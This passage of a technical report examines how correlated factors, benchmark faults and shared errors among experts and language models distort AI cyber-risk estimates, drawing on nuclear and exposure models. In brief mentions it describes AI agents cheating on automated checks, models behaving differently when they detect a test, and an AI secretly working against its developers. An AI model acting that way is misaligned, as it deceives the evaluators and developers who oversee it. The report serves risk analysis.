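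These challenges also did not include anyone defending the target. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders, which would make tests more realistic but much more expensive. The need for defenders is growing, because a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated networks, according to AISI, the institute that commissioned the trial. Despite these limitations, trials may become the only way to establish a baseline without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect criminals' use of AI to become so common and so hard to detect that crime records will no longer show what attackers achieve without it.

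### Missing mechanisms as causes of correlation

Some of the mechanisms on Roger's list would make the factors correlated. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and profits attract groups in proportion to the success rate, so there are 5 groups in the first case and 15 in the second. At 200 attempts per group, there are 50 or 450 successful attacks, an average of 250. A simulation that draws the number of groups and the success rate independently gives an average of 200.

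Defenders' responses can produce a negative correlation. If companies protect themselves better when there are many attackers, 15 groups might face a success rate of 5%, and 5 groups a rate of 15%. In both cases, 150 attacks succeed. The separate distributions of groups and success rates are the same in all three calculations, so the difference between 150, 200 and 250 comes entirely from dependence.

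However, adding correlation does not correct every omission. If the analyst had fixed the number of groups at ten, the baseline without AI, the simulation would give an average of 200 successful attacks whatever the correlation, because a constant cannot vary with anything. Adding correlation also cannot account for an attack method that the model leaves out. In such cases, Roger is right that the structure has to come first.

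The cause of a correlation also affects what a policy would achieve. Suppose a law on software updates halves the success rate. If criminals respond to profit in the way described above, the number of groups also halves, and damage falls by three quarters. If the two factors were correlated only because better AI had raised both, the number of groups would stay the same and damage would fall by half. A copula could describe either situation equally well, so an analyst who wants to compare policies needs a model that specifies which factor affects the other.

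Roger has made a similar point about dependence elsewhere. AI companies try to train their systems to have the intended goals, and they build safeguards in case the training fails. Roger argues that discovering that an AI system is secretly working against its developers should lower confidence in those safeguards, because the system is probably more capable than the developers thought, and whatever went wrong in training may have damaged the safeguards too. Correlation is therefore one of the crucial considerations when an analyst multiplies the chance of such a system by the chance that the safeguards would then fail.

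When experts have limited time, a sensible first check is to ask them to estimate the total as well as the factors. Krys says that SaferAI would like to do this and use the direct answers to find unrealistic parts of its models. A large gap between the direct estimate and the total calculated from the factors could come from a missing mechanism, an ignored correlation or a poor direct guess. The analyst could then add a suspected mechanism, such as the response to profit, and see whether the gap narrows. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models with different structures, because comparing them where their results diverge shows which assumptions matter most. Models that disagree about total damage may still rank the possible defences in the same order, which can be enough to choose a defence.

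## How strongly the factors are likely to move together

The four views differ partly because their holders disagree about how strongly the factors in a risk model still move together once the analyst knows the benchmark score. Conditioning on the score is enough if that correlation is close to zero, but if it is 0.5, drawing each factor separately leaves out important dependence. The correlation could arise because AI systems that are good at one attack step tend to be good at the others, because one person or language model estimated every factor, or because the score is wrong.

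### One general ability behind many tests

Researchers have looked for a general ability in AI using a method borrowed from intelligence testing. They put scores in a table, with one row per AI system and one column per test, and find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across systems, called the first principal component. If it accounts for almost all the variation in the table, a single number per system is nearly enough to predict every score.

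Even unrelated tests have a first component, so its share of the variation is easier to interpret as a correlation. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

For twelve tests, that is 8% if r is 0 and 82% if r is 0.8.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied the method to twelve benchmarks and 96 versions of recent models, using a leaderboard from July 2026. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five benchmarks and 19 models, then repeated the analysis for separate periods with four of the benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks.

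| Tests | AI systems | Share of variation explained | Correlation implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 general benchmarks | 96 | 79% | 0.78 |
| 5 general benchmarks | 19 | 90% | 0.88 |
| 4 of these five, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.89 |
| 4 of these five, from September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.52 |
| 23 cybersecurity tasks | 10 | 95% | 0.95 |

The formula gives too high a figure if some pairs of tests are more closely related than others. In Krakauer's last period, for example, the average correlation was 0.43. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result from a related method applied to 156 models and ten benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75% of the variation.

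The cybersecurity result is the most relevant and the easiest to overinterpret. Most of the 23 tasks involve answering questions about security or classifying known flaws, and they don't include Cybench or BountyBench. The ten models ranged from small eight-billion-parameter models to GPT-5.4. Such a wide range raises the correlation between any two tests, much as height and reading ability correlate among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

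For AI systems, the equivalent of age is release date. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the first factor's share of the variation the tests share fell from 75% to 60%, although the sample was too small to rule out no fall. Zhu also describes an earlier analysis by Ryan Kearns, in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The drop to 64% in Krakauer's last period may mean that models trained to reason at length have begun to specialise, but four models are too few to establish that.

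Someone comparing two systems released in the same month should use a correlation adjusted for date. A forecaster who doesn't know how fast AI will improve should not adjust for date, because faster progress would probably raise the scores on both hacking benchmarks.

Treating Cybench and BountyBench as independent inputs is a poor approximation for such a forecast. In the earlier example of a five-step attack with either weak or strong AI, drawing the two scores separately gave an average success probability of 0.022, and using one draw for both gave 0.039. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, they match in 90% of runs and the average is 0.036, so separate draws give a result 37% too low and a shared draw gives one 9% too high. This matters most for the weaker AI that many criminals use, because the best systems already solve all of Cybench, which leaves little to forecast there.

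The two benchmarks should still have separate nodes below a common parent. Zhu used models' scores on other benchmarks to predict their scores on four benchmarks of paid professional work. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The gain was small and disappeared with some prediction methods, but it suggests that a single average leaves out some useful information.

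### What remains once one score is known

A general ability creates correlation even after the analyst knows a score, because no single test measures that ability perfectly. Suppose that a benchmark and two hacking skills, such as running malicious code and gaining administrator rights, all have the same correlation r with one another. Once the benchmark score is fixed, the correlation between the two skills is

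(r − r²) / (1 − r²) = r / (1 + r).

| Correlation between any two abilities | Correlation left between two skills when the score is known | Standard deviation left in each skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.32 | 88% |
| 0.78 | 0.44 | 63% |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 31% |

The remaining correlation is about 0.3 to 0.5 across the full range of values that researchers have found. A stronger general ability hardly changes this correlation but reduces the remaining uncertainty. In the bottom row, two skills still move together, but neither can move far from what the score implies.

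These figures are a rough upper guide for the technical steps of an attack, because an expert's range for each step also includes uncertainty unrelated to AI ability. If half the variance for each step comes from uncertainty specific to that step, a correlation of 0.44 falls to 0.22. The figures are even less informative about the number of criminal groups or the size of a ransom, which are not AI skills.

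### Experts who are consistently high or low

An expert who overrates AI in general would set every factor too high. An analyst would have to compare each expert's answers across factors to find out whether SaferAI's nine experts did this. The coherence scores that Murray and colleagues published, which range from 0.08 to 0.8, don't measure this tendency.

The correlations described earlier are between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's guesses from the group mean. An expert with a low score may have been overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others.

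The coherence score does not depend on whether an expert's guesses are above or below the group mean, so it does not measure correlation across factors. Suppose one expert guesses 5, 10 and 20 points above the mean on three factors and gives ranges of 10, 20 and 40 points. A second expert gives the same ranges but guesses 5 points above, 10 below and 20 above. Both get a perfect score of 1, although only the first is consistently high. An expert who is overconfident about everything can also score 1. If all of an expert's ranges are half as wide as they should be, their order is unchanged, so the score is too.

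SaferAI's pilot study offers slight evidence that some experts' optimism or pessimism carries over from one question to the next. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked two groups of experts how likely criminals would be to create working malware with AI at five different levels of ability. *Scalable Delphi* compares the groups and finds that one gave systematically lower estimates, with an average gap of 16.6 percentage points. But the experts discussed their answers within each group, so one persuasive member could have caused much of the gap. All five questions also concerned the same risk factor, and someone who is pessimistic about malware may have ordinary views about how many criminals will attack.

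### Language models that make the same mistakes

For eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the estimates come from five personas of a single language model. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers several hundred models and finds more agreement on wrong answers among related models and among more accurate ones, so better models may not be more independent.

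Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the problem as a number of independent opinions. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their combined opinion is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 independent judges. However many similar models Kohli added, the total could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators on the same questions was 5.8. The difficulty of the questions, as measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the models' shared errors, so Eckhardt and Lee's account of why separately written programs fail together is not the whole story here.

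SaferAI's questions resemble forecasting more than sentence comparison, and the correlation may be higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some error correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If five personas also had an error correlation of 0.77, they would count as 1.2 independent experts under the formula. Nine people with a correlation of 0.2 would count as 3.5.

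Some evidence points the other way. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) finds that different models given the same personas rarely converged in security surveys, and that one model's answers varied between runs. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports that personas widen the range of opinions a model produces, with most of the gain coming from the first, brief description. But varied answers can still share an error. For example, five personas could offer different arguments and all underestimate the number of attackers. Averaging many runs reduces random variation but not that shared bias.

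*Scalable Delphi* reports the most direct test, which used SaferAI's ransomware questions and adapted its personas. Different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of one another's answers, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. SaferAI used one round without such a summary, so its personas probably kept more of their differences. But even before the summary, the choice of model affected the answers more than the choice of persona did.

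In the same experiment, an ambiguous briefing led most of the personas to make the same mistake, so their similar answers looked like agreement. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a ransom of $550,000 if the victim does. Asked how AI would change the ransom, four of the five personas on each of two models started from $165,000, the product of these figures, instead of $550,000. Multiplying by 30% again in a risk model would give a baseline damage per successful attack of about $700,000 instead of $815,000. When the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

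A model's outlook may also carry over from one factor to another. At high levels of AI ability, Claude Opus 4.1 expected larger increases than GPT-5.1 in both the number of criminal groups and the number of attempts per group. Two models are too few to calculate a correlation, but SaferAI could improve its method by collecting estimates from several underlying models and drawing all the factors in each run from one of them, as it already does with personas. This would account for differences between models but not for any bias they share. Jackson and colleagues warn that shared bias is a particular risk here because the systems estimating the danger have the same basic design as those being assessed.

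### Faults that shift every factor at once

A fault in a benchmark score is the clearest common cause, since it affects every factor that depends on the score. Some faults make an AI system look less able than it is. Berriche and colleagues found that one cybersecurity benchmark limited answers to five tokens, or fragments of words, although the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because the error messages happened to contain some of the right letters. With the higher limit it scored 81.4%. A fault that lowered the score by ten points would be harder to notice, because it could easily be mistaken for a lack of ability.

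Attackers can also improve a model after testing ends. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes Princeton experiments in which less than $36 of computing time raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% compared with the original agent. Even a perfect pre-release test would then understate the capability available to some criminals.

Contamination has the opposite effect. If a model has seen the answers during training, its score exaggerates what it can do on new problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found signs of leaked answers among its 568 forecasting questions, and removing the suspect ones left 414. Zhu cites work in which removing benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models but changed the annual movement of a price index calculated from the scores by a factor of about 1.6. A stable ranking can therefore be falsely reassuring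 in a risk model, because the damage estimate depends on the level of the scores, which may still be wrong.

Cheating also inflates scores. An AI agent might pass an automated check of its work without finding the flaw it was supposed to find. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about this, and about models that behave differently when they detect a test.

SaferAI's method for converting results into a level is sensitive to the result on a single task. The best system of October 2025 reached level 14 on BountyBench because the positions of the tasks it solved added up to 113. If it had cheated on the hardest of them, at position 41, the total without that task would be 72, which corresponds to level 11. If poor testing had hidden a success at position 40, the total should have been 153, which corresponds to level 17.

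The difficulty ranking can be wrong too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes that Cybench's difficulty labels do not always match how difficult tasks are for AI, and that some models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones.

A change of level affects the result only if it crosses one of the tasks for which SaferAI has estimates. When it does, all five BountyBench factors change together. Suppose that each should be 10% higher. Damage is then too low by a factor of

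1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61.

Five independent errors of 10%, some upward and some downward, would typically change the total by only about 24%. A single fault in Cybench could raise the estimates for two attack steps, the chance that a victim pays, the ransom and the recovery cost by 10% each. The total would then rise by 36%, and it would rise further if the ransom made up all of the damage. A fault in testing software used for both benchmarks would more than double the total, even with no factor wrong by more than 10%.

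Contamination and cheating can partly offset the effects of weak testing and later improvements, but any error left in the score still shifts every factor based on that score in the same direction. If an analyst represents this error with a distribution over scores, as suggested earlier, its spread should depend on how the model was tested, and should be wider if the testers made few attempts to bring out the model's abilities.

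### Measuring the correlation

The easiest way to get evidence is to use existing data. According to *Scalable Delphi*, SaferAI has published the individual estimates from both its expert studies. The ransomware study has nine experts' estimates for ten risk factors, so an analyst could calculate how far above or below the group each expert was on each factor and see whether the same experts were high throughout. The pilot can't be used this way because it covers only one factor.

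With only nine people, a correlation of 0.5 between two factors would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.25 to 0.87. Averaging over all 45 pairs of factors would give a more stable estimate, though every pair would depend on the same nine people. The raw estimates would show how much dependence the simulation captures by drawing from one expert at a time, but they would be only indirect evidence about the errors within one expert's own ranges.

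The direct questions about dependence described earlier can capture those errors. With a language model, researchers can also easily repeat the whole exercise. They could add evidence to the briefing, such as a report that AI performs poorly against active defenders, and record which of the ten estimates change. Each repetition should start a fresh conversation, because the model may otherwise adjust its later answers to match earlier ones. This would measure how the model connects the factors, which may differ from how they are connected in the world.

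Trials with human participants could supply that missing check. Suppose 100 people with the same AI attempt two attack steps, and 40 succeed at each. If the two outcomes were independent, about 16 would succeed at both. If 28 did, the correlation would be 0.5. A trial like RAND's could provide such counts if the tasks were easy enough for a reasonable number to succeed.

That correlation would mostly reflect differences in skill between participants, which the risk model handles through conditional probabilities. To measure how mapping errors move together, researchers would need to repeat the trial with several AI systems. They would first ask experts to use each system's benchmark score to predict the success rate at each step, then compare the predictions with the results. The errors would be strongly correlated if the predictions were too low at every step for one system and too high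 at every step for another. The sample size for this purpose is the number of AI systems, so a trial with only two would reveal little about mapping error, no matter how many people took part.

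## How much an ignored correlation changes the result

A correlation between risk factors is worth modeling only if including it would change a conclusion. People who agree on the size of a correlation can still disagree about whether it would change the conclusion. The same correlation can increase an estimate of total damage several-fold, barely affect the estimated frequency of accidents at a power plant, and reduce the uncertainty about how much AI has raised a risk.

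### Four factors multiplied together

Suppose, for illustration, that a risk is the product of four factors, such as attackers, attempts, success and damage. Each factor is lognormal with a log standard deviation (the standard deviation of its natural logarithm) of 0.8, so its 95th percentile is 3.7 times its median. Every pair of factors has the same correlation, ρ, on the log scale.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so its variance is the sum of four variances and twelve covariances:

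4 × 0.8² + 12 × 0.8² × ρ = 2.56 + 7.68ρ.

For a lognormal quantity, the mean divided by the median is e raised to half this variance. The 95th percentile divided by the median is e raised to 1.645 times the square root of the variance.

| Correlation | Log variance | Mean, relative to median | 95th percentile, relative to median | Chance of exceeding ten times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 8% |
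| 0.2 | 4.10 | 7.8 | 28 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 6.40 | 24.5 | 64 | 18% |
| 1 | 10.24 | 167 | 193 | 24% |

The median is the same in every row. A correlation of 0.2, which many people would call weak, more than doubles the mean, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it almost sevenfold. The mean also grows faster than the 95th percentile. With perfect correlation, the mean is just below the 95th percentile, and only about one run in 18 exceeds the mean.

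A simulation may therefore estimate the mean badly even with the right correlation. Deng calculates that a single lognormal failure probability with an error factor of 10 needs about 170,000 draws to give a 90% confidence interval for the mean with a width of 2% of the mean. In the four-factor example, 100,000 draws give a standard error of 1% of the mean if the factors are independent, 8% if ρ is 0.5, and 53% if ρ is 1.

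Each pair of correlated factors affects the mean of the product separately. If two factors have log standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the mean by exp(ρσᵢσⱼ). For a pair in the example with a correlation of 0.5, that is exp(0.32), an increase of 38%. If both log standard deviations were 0.3, the increase would be 5%. Analysts can use this formula to decide which pairs to ask experts about.

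The effect is largest when the factors are about equally uncertain. If one factor had a log standard deviation of 1.5 and the other three had about 0.32 each, the total variance under independence would be the same, but a correlation of 0.5 would multiply the mean by 2.4 instead of 6.8. The factors in SaferAI's models seem to be about equally uncertain. Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how far the distribution of total risk moves when one factor is fixed, and found that all four kinds of factor contributed similarly.

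The overall spread in the example is also realistic. Its four independent factors give a log standard deviation of 1.6, and a lognormal distribution with that log standard deviation has a 95th percentile about 190 times its 5th. The language model's ransomware estimates for October 2025 had the same ratio.

### Factors that cannot exceed 1

The example exaggerates the effect for factors that are probabilities. The true number of criminal groups could be ten times the best guess, but if the best guess for a success rate is 50%, the true rate can be at most twice that.

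Suppose four probabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the mean of their product is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. If they always have the same value, the mean is 0.2, which is 3.2 times as high. With a range of 20% to 90%, which is SaferAI's range for running malicious code without AI, the mean is only 1.8 times as high under perfect correlation as under independence. In the lognormal example, it is 46 times as high.

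The mean of a product of probabilities also has an upper limit. The product is never larger than any one of the probabilities, so its mean cannot exceed the smallest of their means. If each of four steps has a mean success rate of 85%, the product averages 52% under independence and at most 85% under any correlation. The limit is much looser when success is rare. For four steps with a mean of 5% each, it is 8,000 times the result under independence.

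In the ransomware model, most of the AI-dependent attack steps have baseline success rates between 50% and 80%. Correlations between quantities, such as the number of groups and the attempts each group makes, could therefore change the mean the most. SaferAI's human experts disagreed most about these factors, and evidence about AI systems' skills is least useful for estimating how these quantities are correlated.

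### Why correlation can narrow the range for uplift

Many questions about AI concern the change in a risk rather than its level. An analyst might divide total damage with AI by total damage without it to get an uplift ratio. Correlation between the two totals makes this ratio less uncertain, because an error that raises both cancels out.

Suppose that each total has a log standard deviation of 1.6. If r is the correlation between their logarithms, the log variance of the ratio is

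1.6² + 1.6² − 2 × 1.6² × r = 5.12(1 − r).

| Correlation between the two totals | 95th percentile of the ratio, relative to its median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 |

A high correlation is plausible, because many of the unknowns are the same with and without AI. If there are really 30 ransomware groups instead of ten, there will probably be more groups than expected in both cases. SaferAI's procedure strengthens the correlation because the experts saw the baseline value before they estimated the value with AI, so a baseline that is too low will tend to make both figures too low.

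Mapping error does not cancel in this way, because it affects only the total with AI. Suppose AI multiplies each of four factors by an uncertain amount with a log standard deviation of 0.3, and everything else cancels. The 95th percentile of the uplift ratio is then 2.7 times its median if the four multipliers are independent, and 4.8 times if their correlation is 0.5. Simulating the two totals separately is therefore likely to overstate the uncertainty about uplift, and drawing the multipliers independently is likely to understate it.

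### Error bars and attribution

SaferAI's uplift charts divide by the mean baseline risk instead of simulating a ratio. The height of each bar is the mean risk with AI divided by that mean. The error bar covers the middle half of the distribution of risk with AI, divided by the same fixed number. Murray and colleagues accurately describe the error bar as the uncertainty "intrinsic to the uplifted estimate", but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about uplift.

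Suppose that AI exactly doubles the damage, whatever the damage would have been without it, so there is no uncertainty about uplift. If both totals are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.6, the bar has the correct height of 2, but the error bar runs from 0.19 to 1.6. A reader might conclude that AI could well have reduced the risk. The whole error bar is below the top of the bar because the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its 75th percentile whenever the log standard deviation is above about 1.35. Murray and colleagues report the same pattern for their human experts' estimates.

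Adding correlation between the factors would make such a chart more misleading. If ρ is 0.5 in both totals and AI still exactly doubles the damage, the bar stays at 2, but the error bar runs from 0.01 to 0.45.

The calculation that divides the uplift among the factors has a different problem. It multiplies the factors' means together, but a product of means equals the mean of the product only if the factors are uncorrelated. SaferAI's Shapley values use each factor's mean with and without AI, so each factor's share depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its two means.

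For example, suppose that without AI there are 10 groups with a success rate of 5%. With AI, there is an equal chance of 10 groups with a success rate of 5% or 30 groups with a success rate of 15%. The mean number of groups doubles to 20, and the mean success rate doubles to 10%, so SaferAI's method would divide a fourfold increase equally between the two factors. But the average number of successes per round of attempts rises fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.5. The missing factor of 1.25 comes from the two factors rising together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

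SaferAI's mean total includes the correlation due to disagreement between experts, which the product of factor means leaves out. The researchers could divide the mean total by that product to see how much this correlation raises the estimated damage. They would need no new data, though the result would not include errors shared within one expert's estimates.

### Why the effect is usually small in nuclear power plants

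EPRI reports that including state-of-knowledge correlation (SOKC) raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several of the complete nuclear plant models that engineers tested. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) describes an earlier EPRI comparison that also found very small differences.

In *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution*, Choi (2018) used a plant model with 24,083 minimal cut sets, of which 3,641 contained correlated failures. Including the correlation in an exact calculation raised the estimated core damage frequency from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years, or by 0.9%. Choi also ran a 100,000-draw simulation 100 times, and the results had a standard deviation of 1.2%, so the random error in a single simulation was typically larger than the effect of the correlation.

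Choi gives two reasons for such small effects. First, a reactor core can be damaged in many ways, most of which do not involve two failures whose probabilities come from the same data. Second, engineers increasingly estimate failure rates from a plant's own records. If they use separate records for the valves in two systems, an error in one rate no longer implies an error in the other.

A third reason is that common-cause failures often matter far more. Deng's figures for two pumps show the difference in scale:

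| Cause of both pumps failing | Probability |
|---|---|
| Separate failures, with the failure rate drawn separately for each pump | 0.019 in a million |
| Separate failures, with one failure rate for both pumps | 0.058 in a million |
| A common-cause failure | 9.3 in a million |

Once the analyst includes common-cause failures, using one failure rate for both pumps raises the total by only 0.4%.

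The effect is larger when none of these reasons applies. Deng's figures for three pumps without common-cause failures rise 15-fold when all three share one failure rate.

EPRI warns that ignoring a correlation can also distort a change in risk much more than total risk. Suppose that 5% of a plant's calculated risk comes from pairs of correlated failures with an error factor of 5, and that a proposed modification would eliminate only those failures. Ignoring the correlation understates their frequency by a factor of 2.6. The plant's total risk is about 8% higher than the analyst calculated, but the modification's benefit is 160% higher.

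The reassuring results from whole plants don't apply to the ransomware model, which has one main path to damage and no common-cause term that dominates the result. The model is closer to EPRI's exception, the rupture of several valves between high-pressure and low-pressure pipes.

### Evidence from exposure models

Models of exposure to pollution are closer in form to SaferAI's models. An analyst might estimate a person's daily dose of a contaminant by multiplying its concentration in water by the amount the person drinks each day, then dividing by body weight. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992) examined how ignoring correlations affects such estimates in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*. Monte Carlo simulation was spreading quickly at the time, and some specialists feared that people were using it uncritically.

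The number of factors and their spread matter as much as the correlation between them. Later researchers have cited Smith and colleagues, among others, for the view that correlations are especially important when they exceed about 0.7, but this is a poor rule for deciding when to ignore them. If two factors each have a log standard deviation of 0.3, a correlation of 0.7 raises the mean of their product by only 7%. In the four-factor example, a correlation of 0.2 raises the mean by 116%.

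The direction of the effect also depends on the formula. Larger people tend to drink more, so intake and body weight are positively correlated, but the model divides intake by body weight. Suppose intake has a log standard deviation of 0.5 and body weight 0.25. The 95th percentile of intake per kilogram is 2.5 times the median if the two are uncorrelated, but 1.9 times if their correlation is 0.6. An analyst who ignored the correlation would overstate the number of people with very high doses, for the same reason that ignoring a shared baseline overstates the uncertainty about uplift.

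*Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* (Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg, 1995) found that the choice of distribution for each input probably affects the result more than whether correlations are included. In the four-factor example, raising each factor's log standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.2, with no correlation, has the same effect on the product as introducing a correlation of 0.42. If experts give ranges that are a third too narrow, as people often do, correcting the ranges could matter as much as adding a fairly strong correlation.

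This finding is a good reason to check the experts' ranges but a weak reason to leave out correlation, because correlation has a larger effect when the ranges are wider. A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the mean by 75 when the log standard deviation is 1.2, compared with 6.8 at the original spread.

An analyst who includes correlation has to choose an algorithm to generate it. *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (Haas, 1999) compared the widely used Iman-Conover method with copulas and showed that this choice could substantially affect the results.

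### A survey about AI catastrophe

The most direct test of correlation in a model of AI risk comes from an essay that Froolow (2022), *Dissolving AI Risk*, wrote for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Froolow, a health economist, asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about six steps towards a catastrophe. The steps came from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, and each probability was conditional on the steps before it. The contest version, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives these averages:

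| Step, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Average probability |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It gains the power to cause great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
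| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% |

Froolow argued that the product of averages was misleading, because a single low probability makes the whole product low. To show this, Froolow simulated 5,000 sets of answers, taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent. About half of the sets gave a risk below 3%. The headline estimate, a geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

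Choosing a new respondent for each step removes any tendency for the same person to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. SaferAI's procedure preserves that tendency because it takes every factor in a run from one expert. One commenter illustrated the difference with two imaginary forecasters, one who gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and one who gives each step 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6%.

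Froolow called this the strongest argument against the method and checked the survey for it. The answers were more correlated than chance would explain, and more of the correlations were positive than negative, but most involved the step about the difficulty of building safe systems. Another commenter suggested comparing the simulated results with the product of each real respondent's own answers:

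| Summary | Answers mixed between respondents | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Some answers were missing, so the match would not have been perfect even without correlation. Froolow concluded that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, but did not consider this decisive when the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

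The geometric mean is a poor measure of the effect of correlation. A geometric mean of probabilities depends only on the average logarithm of each factor, so correlation cannot change it. Correlation also barely changes a geometric mean of odds when the probabilities are small. The ordinary mean does respond to correlation, and it nearly doubled.

A critic raised a related objection, that Froolow's correlation check should have used the logarithms of the probabilities because the model multiplies them. A fall from 60% to 51% and a fall from 10% to 1% are both nine percentage points, but the first lowers the product by 15% and the second lowers it by 90%. The critic also thought that a few very optimistic people had too much influence.

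Froolow replied that the critic was looking at a table of earlier reviews instead of the new survey. In the survey, Froolow counted five people who gave one probability below 10%, two who gave two, two who gave three, and one who gave four. Froolow accepted this as some evidence of correlation but thought it too weak to overturn the conclusion.

From the counts, the problem appears larger than Froolow allowed. Ten people, or 24% of respondents, gave all 19 low answers. If everyone answered all six questions, scattering those answers at random would leave about 38% of simulated respondents with at least one. The mixing therefore spread the low answers over many more cases, which matters because the essay's main finding was the share of low-risk cases.

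Judged by the Future Fund's thresholds, the correlation did not change the conclusion, but the choice between the geometric mean and the ordinary mean did. The Future Fund had named 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans greatly, and would also have treated an estimate outside the range from 7% to 35% as a major update. The geometric mean is below 3% with or without the correlation, and the ordinary mean is between 7% and 35% in both cases.

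### Testing whether the correlation matters

An analyst can run the same kind of test before asking experts for any correlations. They write down the decision that depends on the model, repeat the calculation with several values of ρ while keeping each factor's distribution fixed, and check whether the decision changes. Clemen and Reilly (1999) included a study of this kind in their worked example of using copulas in decision analysis.

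Suppose a regulator is comparing two kinds of attack. Attack A has a median annual damage of $10 million and four factors, each with a log standard deviation of 0.8. Attack B has a median of $50 million and four factors, each with a log standard deviation of 0.4. The regulator will prioritize the attack with the higher mean damage and require extra safeguards against any attack with more than a 10% chance of causing over $100 million of damage.

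| Correlation within each attack | Mean damage, A | Mean damage, B | Chance of over $100 million, A | Chance of over $100 million, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $36 million | $69 million | 8% | 19% |
| 0.2 | $78 million | $83 million | 13% | 25% |
| 0.5 | $245 million | $111 million | 18% | 29% |

Attack B needs safeguards at every correlation in the table, so the regulator can make that decision without knowing ρ. Attack A crosses the 10% threshold at a correlation of only 0.09 and overtakes B at 0.23. Correlations of this size are plausible for factors that experts infer from one benchmark, so whether A needs safeguards and which attack ranks higher both depend on ρ, which the regulator has not yet estimated.

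The ranking changes because A's factors are more uncertain. If both attacks had four factors with the same spreads and the same correlations, any value of ρ would multiply the two means by the same amount, so their order would not change. SaferAI's advice to use its models for comparisons is therefore safest to follow when the scenarios have similar structures and similar uncertainty, and less safe when comparing an amateur's invoice fraud with a state's attack on a power grid.

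The test should use the statistic that the decision depends on. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount to an expected value, and a change in correlation can affect the two differently. For attack A, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 triples the mean but adds only about five percentage points to the chance of exceeding $100 million. If the decision concerns uplift, the analyst should also vary the correlation between the totals with and without AI.

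In a real model, an analyst could start with a single ρ for every pair, then correlate only the factors that depend on the same benchmark, including negative values where defenders might respond to more attacks. Reusing the same random numbers for each value of ρ prevents random error from looking like an effect of correlation. If the decision changes or nearly changes at a plausible value of ρ, the analyst should repeat the test with a copula that has upper tail dependence, or calculate bounds if the decision requires a guaranteed limit.
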